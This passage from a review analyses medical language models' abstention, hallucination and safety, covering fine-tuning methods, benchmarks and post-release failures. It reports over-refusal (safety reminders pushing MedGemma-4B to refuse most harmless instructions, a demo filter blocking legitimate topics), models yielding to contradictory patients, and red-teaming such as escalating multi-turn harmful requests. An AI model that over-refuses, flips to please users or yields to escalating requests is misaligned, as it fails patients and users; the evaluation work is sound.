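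General models can do much better when the prompt encourages abstention. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, told two models to say "I don't know" when unsure and gave them six worked examples, three of which had "I don't know" as the answer. Llama3-8B-Instruct then declined 78% of questions about invented entities but only 50% of questions with false premises about familiar things. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 86% and 62%. An and colleagues suggest that familiar concepts give models an illusion of knowledge. If so, models should find it harder to decline questions about an invented drug with a familiar ending such as "-cillin" than about one with a wholly strange name, and a benchmark that uses only strange names would overestimate a medical model's safety.

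### Reasoning training

Many recent models learn to reason at length before answering, through training that rewards correct final answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical abstention, cites evidence from Kirichenko and colleagues that this training can make models worse at abstaining. Rewarding only correct answers would encourage guessing, as an exam does when it gives no credit for "I don't know".

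The medical evidence is weak. Machcha and colleagues report that Qwen models abstained slightly less with their "thinking" mode on, but the comparison seems unsound. On AMBOSS, the "thinking" abstention rates for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models equal, to within rounding, the average of the same models' ordinary rates with and without worked examples. The comparison also includes Qwen2.5 models, which have no thinking mode. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference to abstention, but the effect of training can't be inferred from the effect of a prompt.

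Reinforcement learning can instead encourage abstention if "I don't know" is among the available answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used this approach on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The results are hard to judge. For example, when asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, the trained model chose "I Don't Know" because the question lacked context. The paper presents this as a correct abstention, although the answer key marks another option as right. The question is badly worded, so abstaining may have been reasonable, but a standard test would count the reply as over-abstention.

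### Training a model to abstain

Developers usually start abstention training by asking a model many questions. They keep the correct answer to each question the model gets right, replace the other answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result.

The main difficulty is that a right answer doesn't prove knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option medical questions and guesses the rest. About 100 guesses will be right, so about one in seven of the 700 questions labelled "known" will be lucky guesses, and training on them teaches the model to keep guessing. A model may also know an answer but give it in a form that the grader rejects, and training then teaches it to decline a question it could answer. Both errors are most common on questions near the limit of what the model knows.

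An and colleagues try to remove these doubtful examples with a method called GeoDe:

1. Ask the model 10,000 general-knowledge questions and sort them by whether it answers correctly.
2. Fit a logistic regression probe that predicts the group from the model's last-layer activations.
3. Apply the probe to a larger set of questions and compute each one's distance from the probe's boundary, |w·h + b| / ‖w‖, where w·h + b is the probe's score and ‖w‖ is the length of w.
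4. Keep the quarter of the questions that lie farthest from the boundary. Where the probe predicts "known", retain the right answer, and elsewhere substitute "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the model on these questions.

Distance from the boundary seems to identify doubtful labels. For the 10% of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, barely better than guessing. Training Qwen3-8B on the farthest quarter gave a reliability score of 77.6 on trivia, compared with 73.2 for the nearest quarter. The score combines how well the model answers known questions with how well it declines unknown ones.

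GeoDe's advantage over simpler methods is modest. Ordinary labelling by right and wrong answers scored 75.0. Keeping only questions on which ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong raised the score to 76.2, achieving nearly half of GeoDe's gain without a probe.

With GeoDe, Qwen3-8B declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities, compared with 78.2% after ordinary abstention training. Llama3-8B-Instruct declined about 98% with either method. But these tests contain no matching answerable questions, so they don't measure over-abstention.

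The drawback is clearer in an experiment that gave a model a passage containing the answer to each question. Probe-Tuning, an alternative to GeoDe, uses the probe's labels without discarding the doubtful questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Probe-Tuning | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% |
| GeoDe | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% |

GeoDe cut wrong answers by about two thirds, but right answers fell by 15 percentage points. An and colleagues rate this version of GeoDe best on their reliability score, but a hospital might disagree. GeoDe gives 3.8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Probe-Tuning, but also 11.5 fewer right ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for drug doses but not for routine questions about terminology.

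The balance also depends on the training mix. When An and colleagues raised the share of examples with real answers, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate hallucination and over-abstention at the same time. Shi and colleagues found that retraining models on "I don't know" examples made them decline more often but did little to improve their choice of which questions to decline.

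An and colleagues have not tested GeoDe on a medical model or on any model larger than eight billion parameters. A developer who used it on a domain fine-tuned model would have to relabel the questions after fine-tuning, since the original model's labels would teach the fine-tuned model to decline questions about facts it had just learned.

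## Hallucination and safety tests of medical models against their parents

A medical model that rarely abstains will sometimes make up an answer. Several studies compare how often medical and general models hallucinate, but few compare a medical model with its own parent. Studies of harmful requests make that comparison more often, though they measure refusal, which can change without any change in what a model encodes as true.

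### Older and smaller medical models

A comparison of seven general and four medical models on seven hallucination tasks strongly favoured the general models. The median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. A general model scored higher in 27 of the 28 possible pairings, and a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about 1.2% of the time. (The published effect size of 0.64 doesn't match this. Subtracting the one loss from the 27 wins and dividing by 28 gives 0.93.)

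But the medical models were mostly older and smaller. An earlier version of the comparison tested general models such as GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 against PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, all built from Meta's early Llama models. None of these general models was the parent of a medical one. The later version adds MedGemma, which is recent but has at most 27 billion parameters, and compares it with models including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

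The tasks probably favour large models too. In four of the seven tasks in Med-HALT, the benchmark behind the comparison, a model must match research articles with their PubMed numbers or web addresses. Without a search tool, it can do this only from memory. In another task, the model judges whether a suggested answer is right, and in another, whether all the options are wrong. Only the last task, which uses nonsensical medical questions, resembles asking about an invented drug such as dimicillin.

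Better reasoning could also explain much of the general models' lead. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge. Reasoning step by step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.6% to over 97%.

The figures in *Readable but Not Controllable* hold size roughly constant, since all four of its models have seven or eight billion parameters.

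| Model | Built from | Overall hallucination rate | Rate on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B (medical) | Llama-7B | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | Llama-2-7B | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 22.4% |

The table lists the starting models from oldest to newest, and the hallucination rate falls with each newer one. The rates for the two oldest are close to the 75% error rate of random guessing on MedMCQA's four-option questions. If a wrong choice counted as a hallucination, these rates may mean only that the models knew little medicine. The table has no results for Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B themselves, so we can't tell from it whether medical training made them better or worse.

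A newer starting model can do better than an older one even when neither has medical training. On *MedHal* (2025), a test of whether models can recognise hallucinated medical text, Qwen3-8B scores 0.76 and the older Llama-3-8B scores 0.70.

### Recognising false answers

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, also tested recognition. They took 10,000 questions with known answers from PubMedQA, a set based on research abstracts, and created a false answer to each one:

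1. Qwen2.5-14B read the question, the right answer and the supporting text, then wrote a wrong answer of about the same length.
2. GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B each compared the two answers and chose the one that seemed more accurate. The researchers kept a false answer if it fooled at least one of these models, and graded it "hard" if it fooled all three.
3. Another model checked that the false answer did not mean the same thing as the right one.
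4. If repeated attempts failed, the researchers used the false answer most similar to the right one and graded it "easy".

The best model had an F1 of only 0.625 at flagging the hard answers. If half the answers in the test were false, it could have scored 0.67 by flagging every answer.

General models did better than medically fine-tuned ones. The way the false answers were selected doesn't explain this lead, because nearly all of them had already fooled a general model, which should have put general models at a disadvantage. But the test provides little evidence about invented facts, because about 76% of the false answers misread the question and only 0.5% fabricated evidence. In one example, the question is whether vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer says that it is a water-soluble vitamin. This is true but doesn't answer the question, so a model could fail to flag it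 and still be good at separating true claims from false ones.

Pandit and colleagues also gave the models relevant medical knowledge and let them answer "not sure". Together these changes improved precision (the share of flags that are right) and F1 by up to 38%. A model that can skip doubtful cases should gain some precision. Suppose a model flags 50 answers and 35 of the flags are right, a precision of 70%. If it switches to "not sure" on ten of the 50, including six of its wrong flags, precision rises to 31 out of 40, or 77.5%, but the model now misses four false answers that it used to catch. A hospital would need to know how often a model answers "not sure" before judging whether the trade was worthwhile.

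### MedGemma and Gemma 3

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested both MedGemma and its parent family, Gemma 3. In the first test, the researchers changed one instruction on MedQA exam questions to say that more than one option could be correct. Median accuracy across 16 models fell from 86% to 80%, but the scores of MedGemma and Gemma 3 both fell by more than 35%. MedGemma therefore probably inherited this weakness instead of acquiring it through medical training.

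An automated attacker then tried for up to five rounds to change answers that each model had initially got right. It succeeded about 94% of the time overall and 98% against open models. Because the models failed so often, the test can hardly distinguish a specialist from its parent.

Pan and colleagues also found that MedGemma ranked higher among the models on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions that physicians helped write, than on the exam questions. Medical training may have helped it more with realistic questions than its exam scores suggest, although its rank also depends on how the other models did.

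### Contradictory patients and demographic details

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, compared Qwen3-8B with a version given supervised fine-tuning on medical text. They wrote new clinical cases so that neither model could have seen them in training.

One test used 40 cases, each with a clean version and a contradictory version in which the patient denied something the clinical findings showed, such as heavy drinking when liver tests pointed to alcohol. The researchers counted a "flip" when a model judged the clean version correctly and the contradictory one wrongly. A separate test changed the patient's gender, age or place of residence in ways that should not have affected the clinical judgment.

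| Test | Qwen3-8B | Medical version | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: correct judgments that flipped | 9 of 33 (27%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 0.11 |
| Demographics: pairs with biased judgments | 6 of 40 (15%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 0.11 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test on these counts. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, though two gaps in the same direction are somewhat more persuasive than one. Both models judged the same cases, so a paired test would be better and might give a different p-value.

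Shen and colleagues report much smaller p-values, but for other comparisons. They report 0.0005 for the medical model's answers before and after the contradiction, and 0.027 for its demographic bias against that of DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro, neither of which is its parent.

They also say that the medical model's clean results gave no warning of the problem. Those results seem to have given some warning, because the table's denominators show that the medical model judged only 28 of the 40 clean cases correctly, compared with the parent's 33. A further test, which rewrote urgent symptoms in everyday language, flipped 29% of the medical model's correct judgments and 21% of the parent's, a difference well within chance.

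Nor did the medical model get worse on every measure, as Shen and colleagues claim. They score how well a model extracts clinical facts with the index

MI = (recall × purity) / log₁₀(number of tokens + 1),

where recall is the share of relevant facts that the model finds and purity is the share of its reported facts that are relevant. With irrelevant detail added to the cases, the index fell from 1.17 in the parent to 0.64 in the medical model. With emotional language added, it rose from 0.05 to 0.27. The scale is hard to interpret, because a perfect answer of 99 tokens should score 0.5 by this formula, yet some published scores are above 6.

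If the contradiction result is real, it concerns what a model outputs under pressure. The medical model gave the right judgment in the clean version of every case where its judgment later flipped, so missing knowledge does not explain the flips. GPT-5 flipped on 27% of its correct judgments, the same rate as Qwen3-8B, so this failure requires neither medical training nor small size. Running a truth probe on the contradictory cases could show whether the model still encodes the right diagnosis when its answer agrees with the patient.

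### Harmful requests in longer conversations

The results in *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) are much less likely to be due to chance. The benchmark contains 2,345 Japanese conversations in which a user's requests grow more harmful over three turns. Two other language models score each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

Liu and colleagues compared the II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The average score fell by 1.10 points at 8 billion parameters (from 5.60 to 4.50) and by 1.55 at 32 billion (from 6.40 to 4.85). Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error on each average would be only about 0.12. The true margin is wider because the conversations share themes and methods of persuasion, but it is probably not wide enough to explain drops this large.

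The drop was larger at 32 billion parameters, so larger models aren't necessarily protected. But both pairs come from one family of medical models, and the study has no control models with the same amount of non-medical training. It also tested two MedGemma models but not Gemma 3, so it can't show whether their medical training had the same effect.

Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Single questions are therefore not enough to compare a specialist with its parent, because the two could look equally safe on the first turn and differ only later.

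### Why two studies disagree about UltraMedical and Aloe

Two other studies from 2026 found opposite results on the same families of medical models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) sent models 1,100 requests for dangerous medical information and had another model judge whether each reply contained unsafe content. They report that the share of replies judged unsafe rose by 59.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, the model that was overconfident in the calibration tests, and fell by 35.8 points in Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B.

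Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and counted how often a model's reply or plan of action broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The UltraMedical models broke these principles less often than their general counterparts, and the Aloe models broke them more often than theirs.

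The disagreement over Aloe comes mostly from the choice of baseline. Li and colleagues compared Aloe with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no assistant training, but UltraMedical with Meta's finished assistant. The table shows how each model compares with both baselines.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Change from base model (59.7%) | Change from Meta's assistant (1.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
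| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | +1.5 points | +59.6 points |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | −35.8 points | +22.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | −54.9 points | +3.2 points |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT (general) | 4.5% | −55.2 points | +2.9 points |

Aloe is clearly less safe than Meta's assistant, which agrees with Nakao and Takemoto's result. Their general models were presumably assistants, since the robot task requires following instructions.

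UltraMedical's unsafe rate is almost the same as the base model's. Li and colleagues list Meta's assistant as its parent, but its developers may have started from the base model. If they did, UltraMedical lacks refusal behaviour because the base model had little to begin with and the later training didn't add it. If they started from the assistant, the training removed almost all of its refusal behaviour. The published rise of 59.6 points is consistent with both possibilities.

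The last two rows make a fairer comparison because, according to Li and colleagues, both models started from Meta's assistant. One had medical fine-tuning and the other general fine-tuning, and their unsafe rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, or about three requests in 1,100. Here the medical content seems to have added almost no harm beyond that of further training in general. But the two training recipes may differ in other ways, so this is only a rough control.

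Test difficulty probably explains more of the disagreement over UltraMedical than the choice of baseline or the model version. The disagreement remains when the baseline is the same, and both studies included an UltraMedical model based on Llama 3.1. Meta's assistant gave unsafe replies to only 1.6% of Li and colleagues' requests, so a model built from it could hardly improve. In the robot test, every Llama model broke the ethical principles on more than 60% of the instructions, and the average was 80.7%, so there was much more room to improve than to get worse.

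The robot test also requires a model to produce a correctly formatted command that uses one of 11 robot actions, so a model that is bad at this might do less harm simply because its plans don't work. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in a heavily compressed Qwen model, which had one of the lowest flip rates in the contradiction test but extracted very little clinical information. Nakao and Takemoto also gave every model harmless instructions, but their main measure counted explicit refusals. The share of harmless instructions that UltraMedical and its parent completed would be more informative.

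In seven of Nakao and Takemoto's 14 pairs, the medical model had a lower violation rate, and the rate fell by 3.4 points on average across all the pairs (p = 0.45). Medical training may still affect safety, because the average combines models that improved with models that got worse. Even within the MedGemma family, the 4-billion-parameter version had a higher violation rate than its general counterpart, while the 27-billion-parameter version had a lower one.

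### Why an unsafe answer can be a true one

None of these safety results shows that a medical model has lost its encoding of truth, because a model can fail a safety test with an accurate answer. An accurate answer to a harmful request can be more dangerous than an inaccurate one, as when a model correctly tells someone who wants to hurt a patient how two drugs interact.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 59.7% of Li and colleagues' requests, and the assistant version to 1.6%. Du and colleagues compared the same two versions and found very similar truth directions but a changed refusal direction. Two models can therefore differ by 58 percentage points in unsafe replies while encoding plain facts in much the same way.

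A model could also fail in the opposite way, by refusing every request for dangerous information but still describing the approved uses of dimicillin, because a question about an unfamiliar antibiotic isn't harmful.

Li and colleagues argue that medical fine-tuning makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on, which would suggest that models keep their medical knowledge even as they become less likely to refuse. Their overall figures give this mixed support. About 78% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers contained guidance that someone could use directly, compared with 87% for OpenBioLLM-8B. The shares for two general assistants, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were 81% and 90%. UltraMedical gave many more unsafe answers than either general assistant, but those answers were no more likely to contain directly usable guidance.

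Refusal and abstention might still deteriorate together if fine-tuning weakens assistant behaviour in general. MedGemma-4B fits this pattern, since it abstained less than its parent on exam questions and broke more rules in the robot test. But its parent hardly ever abstained, and one pair of models isn't enough to establish a common cause. Researchers could test the idea by giving several matched pairs both harmful requests and unanswerable questions.

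### Restoring refusal

Li and colleagues attribute Aloe's relatively good result to safety-focused medical examples in its training data. If they are right, the examples helped considerably, but less than ordinary assistant training. Aloe improved on the base model by 35.8 points, about 62% of the 58.1-point improvement in Meta's own assistant.

A second Aloe model, built from Qwen2.5-7B, gave unsafe replies to 22.6% of the requests, close to the Llama version's 23.9%. The companies' own assistants differed far more, at 20.7% for Qwen and 1.6% for Llama. The Aloe training recipe therefore seems to have influenced the result more than the choice of base model did. However, Li and colleagues did not test a version of Aloe without the safety examples, so its ordinary instruction data may partly explain the result.

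Developers who want a Llama-based medical model may get a safer one by starting from the finished assistant than by rebuilding its safety training. The medical model built this way had an unsafe rate of only 4.8%. But the II-Medical results show that developers who start from an assistant still need to check each new version.

Some remedies avoid retraining. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates, but the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. MedGemma-4B's refusals of harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, so the reminders made it refuse more often without helping it distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones.

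Filters that screen requests before they reach the model are more effective at stopping harm. One such filter, Llama Guard, cut OpenBioLLM-8B's unsafe rate from 61.8% to 0.1%, but it also blocked about 7% of harmless clinical questions. With Meta's assistant, it reduced a score for safe and helpful replies from 96.2 to 1.3, because users received a standard refusal instead of the assistant's advice on where to get help. Because such filters examine only the request, they would not stop a medical model from inventing a dose in reply to an innocent question.

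## Case reports: clinical and scientific AI that failed after release

The tests described so far mostly used questions that researchers wrote for them. Case reports show how systems fail once other people use them. Of the five systems below, only Google's Med-Gemini is known to have been fine-tuned for its domain.

### Med-Gemini and the "basilar ganglia"

Google introduced Med-Gemini in May 2024 as a family of medical models fine-tuned from its general model, Gemini. Corrado and Barral (2024), in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, listed writing radiology reports among the tasks such models might help with. The technical paper, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), describes 7 million training examples from 3.7 million medical images and cases.

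One of the models wrote reports on CT scans. Google tested it on 92 head and neck scans. Radiologists compared the model's report with the original for each scan, without knowing which was which, and judged 53% of the model's reports clinically acceptable. With 92 scans, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

Google's example of a finding that radiologists had missed was an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an area of dead brain tissue. The "basilar ganglia" do not exist. The name merges the basal ganglia, which help control movement, with the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the paper had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals had reviewed it. The neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the mistake and told Google, which corrected the word in its blog post without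 saying so. After Moore objected publicly, Google restored the original output and added a caption saying that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data.

If Google is right, fine-tuning probably caused the error by teaching the model a wrong name, not by erasing a distinction. The model could still correctly encode which part of the brain was damaged. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. If he is right, the model may have blended two similar names, which would resemble the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between invented and real places. Counting how often "basilar ganglia" appears in the training reports would help decide between these explanations, but Google gave no count in its caption.

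The paper has no CT reports from a general Gemini model, so it can't show whether the parent model would have made the same mistake. For chest X-rays, it compares Med-Gemini with Gemini Ultra, a general model that may not be its exact parent. The table gives F1 scores for each finding.

| Finding | Hospital used in training: Gemini Ultra → Med-Gemini | Different hospital: Gemini Ultra → Med-Gemini |
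|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 86.4 → 86.8 | 46.2 → 32.7 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 88.1 → 99.8 | 51.1 → 49.7 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 94.6 → 94.1 | 51.5 → 72.0 |
| Average of five findings | 86.8 → 90.7 | 42.6 → 48.3 |

Med-Gemini did better than the general model on average at both hospitals, but at the second it was 13.5 points worse at finding edema. The drop from the first hospital to the second is partly an artefact, because Google had corrected the labels for the first hospital's images. On three eye-disease tasks, Med-Gemini called most cases negative, which the paper attributes to the mix of training data. This looks like UltraMedical's constant bias towards one answer on medical jargon.

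Google's later medical model, MedGemma, gave different answers about a rib X-ray depending on how Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, worded her question. It found the problem when she included the patient's age and gender, but described a normal chest when she left them out. A single example can't show how often this happens, or whether Gemma would have done better.

### Invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts

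Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive for studying the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. The problem was worse in recordings with long pauses. These were research recordings, so the figures are not an error rate for hospital notes.

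The usual measure of speech recognition can hide this fault. Word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of inserted words and N the number actually spoken. Suppose every clip has 100 words, and Whisper adds a ten-word sentence to one clip in a hundred. The error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, even if the added sentence names a drug the patient never took. For a clip without speech, N is zero and the rate is undefined. When Barański and colleagues tested such clips separately, Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

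Whisper is a general model, so domain fine-tuning played no part in its failure. It is the only system here whose internals researchers have examined for the cause of the failure. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear classifier could detect hallucinations from activations in the part of the model that processes sound. By shifting features derived from those activations, they cut the hallucination rate of Whisper large-v3 on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

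Whisper's invented sentences therefore don't mean that the model lacked the information to avoid them. The same could be true of a medical model that invents a drug's uses, although telling speech from silence is much simpler than telling real drugs from made-up ones.

Errors like these can also spread to other models. Developers trained Distil-Whisper, a smaller model, on transcripts that Whisper had produced. If Google's account of "basilar ganglia" is correct, a diagnostic model has already picked up transcription errors from its training data.

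### Galactica

Meta released Galactica in November 2022 as a language model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers. They expected a curated collection to suit science better than the unfiltered web text used to train other models.

The evidence for Galactica came mostly from benchmarks. The model scored 68.2% on recalling equations, for example, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. But the public demo also let people generate whole articles. Scientists were sharing false and biased output within hours, and Meta took the demo down after three days, according to an MIT Technology Review report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* and in the AI Incident Database. The scientist Michael Black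 warned that such text would be "realistic but wrong or biased" and hard to detect, Silicon Republic reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed people for "casually misusing" the demo, according to Vice.

Taylor and colleagues had already identified some of the missing safeguards. They wrote that the model favoured popular papers when it suggested citations and probably needed additions before production use, and that a way to verify its output was critical for production applications. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that the demo's content filter blocked requests about racism and AIDS. The demo therefore refused some legitimate scientific topics, while it still wrote falsehoods about others.

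We can't tell from Galactica's failure whether scientific text damages a model's grasp of truth, because Meta trained it on scientific text from the start, so it has no parent model to compare with. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is slight evidence against such damage. The largest version scored 26%, compared with 21% for the general model OPT-175B and 19% for BLOOM, another general model. All three scores are poor, and the models differ in too many ways for the gap to show that scientific text helped. Taylor and colleagues concluded more modestly that poor training data can't be the only reason language models do badly on this test.

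Even the effect of training on the papers is uncertain, because Meta mixed 1.3 million prompts (example tasks) into the training data and did not test a model trained without them. The errors that users posted can't be used to calculate an error rate either, since people had little reason to post correct answers.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Among other things, it advises people how urgently to see a clinician, although OpenAI said that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). OpenAI had developed it alongside HealthBench, the set of open-ended health questions, including emergencies, on which MedGemma did relatively well.

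Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health two to four days after its launch. They wrote 60 case descriptions and made 16 versions of each by changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend offered reassurance. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

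The 64 responses came from only two medical situations, each described with and without test results. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It made no such errors in a further 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke. The error rate across both sets is 17%. The 52% error rate in the first set is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general, but the asthma result is still a serious failure.

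In the asthma case, the service's explanations described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but the service discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The service evidently had the relevant medical fact available, and its advice was wrong because of how it weighed the evidence, though a written explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the advice.

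A separate safeguard, a banner offering crisis help, also failed. It appeared in all 16 responses when a patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results to the same description.

ChatGPT Health's evaluators identify the underlying model as a version of GPT-5-mini, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had fine-tuned it on medical text. They did not run the same cases through ordinary GPT-5-mini, so their results can't show whether medical fine-tuning helped or hurt. Newer general models have done better, but on different cases, so the improvement over ChatGPT Health could be smaller than it looks. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 gave insufficiently urgent advice in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk breathing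 problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-measured failure involves a model that Epic Systems released in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals. The model was a form of logistic regression, not a language model. It added up weighted patient measurements to give a risk score, which it recalculated every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

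In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 of those (67%). It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so a hospital would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had often acted already, and only 183 of the 843 stays involved a patient who had not received timely antibiotics.

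Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores calculated after clinicians had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

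Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that results varied greatly between hospitals and were worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

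Epic released a revised model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, versus 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Each health system had adjusted the new version to its own past patients, which Wong and colleagues call fine-tuning, though it is not domain fine-tuning as defined here. Because all four systems made this adjustment, the study can't show how much it helped.

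The revised model still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site would have to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At that sensitivity, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the revised model's AUROC was 0.86 when each hospital stay was assessed as a whole, but 0.62 when each score was assessed separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model.

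The original model's failure shows how misleading a developer's validation can be when the labels differ from what clinicians need to know. It is not evidence about whether fine-tuning damages an encoding of truth, because the model wasn't built from an earlier language model and had no statements to represent as true or false.

### Case reports as evidence

Only the Epic case includes a later test that repeated the developer's kind of measurement and got a clearly lower number. The loss is comparable to the drop in accuracy when researchers move a truth probe to a new corpus. For the language and speech models, the more common problem was that the developer's main tests didn't measure the faults found later. A model that recalls equations well can still write unreliable articles, and one with a low word error rate can still invent sentences. A hospital that repeated those tests on its own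 data might have missed the same faults.

The errors also differ in what it takes to catch them. An expert reading closely can spot "basilar ganglia" on the page. A transcript with an invented sentence may look normal, so someone has to compare it with the recording. When the sepsis model raised no alert, there was nothing to read, and the Michigan researchers found the missed cases only by going back through patient records. Errors that an expert can spot on the page probably reach the press more often, whatever their share of the total.

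Outsiders exposed the fault in all five cases, partly because errors that developers find and fix before release don't lead to case reports. The cases show that internal checks can miss serious faults, but not how often those checks succeed.

The number of published failures also cannot show that specialist models are less reliable, because outsiders may examine them more often. Suppose 10% of each kind have a serious fault, and outsiders examine 50 of 100 specialist systems but only 10 of 100 general ones. They would find about five faulty specialist systems and one faulty general one.

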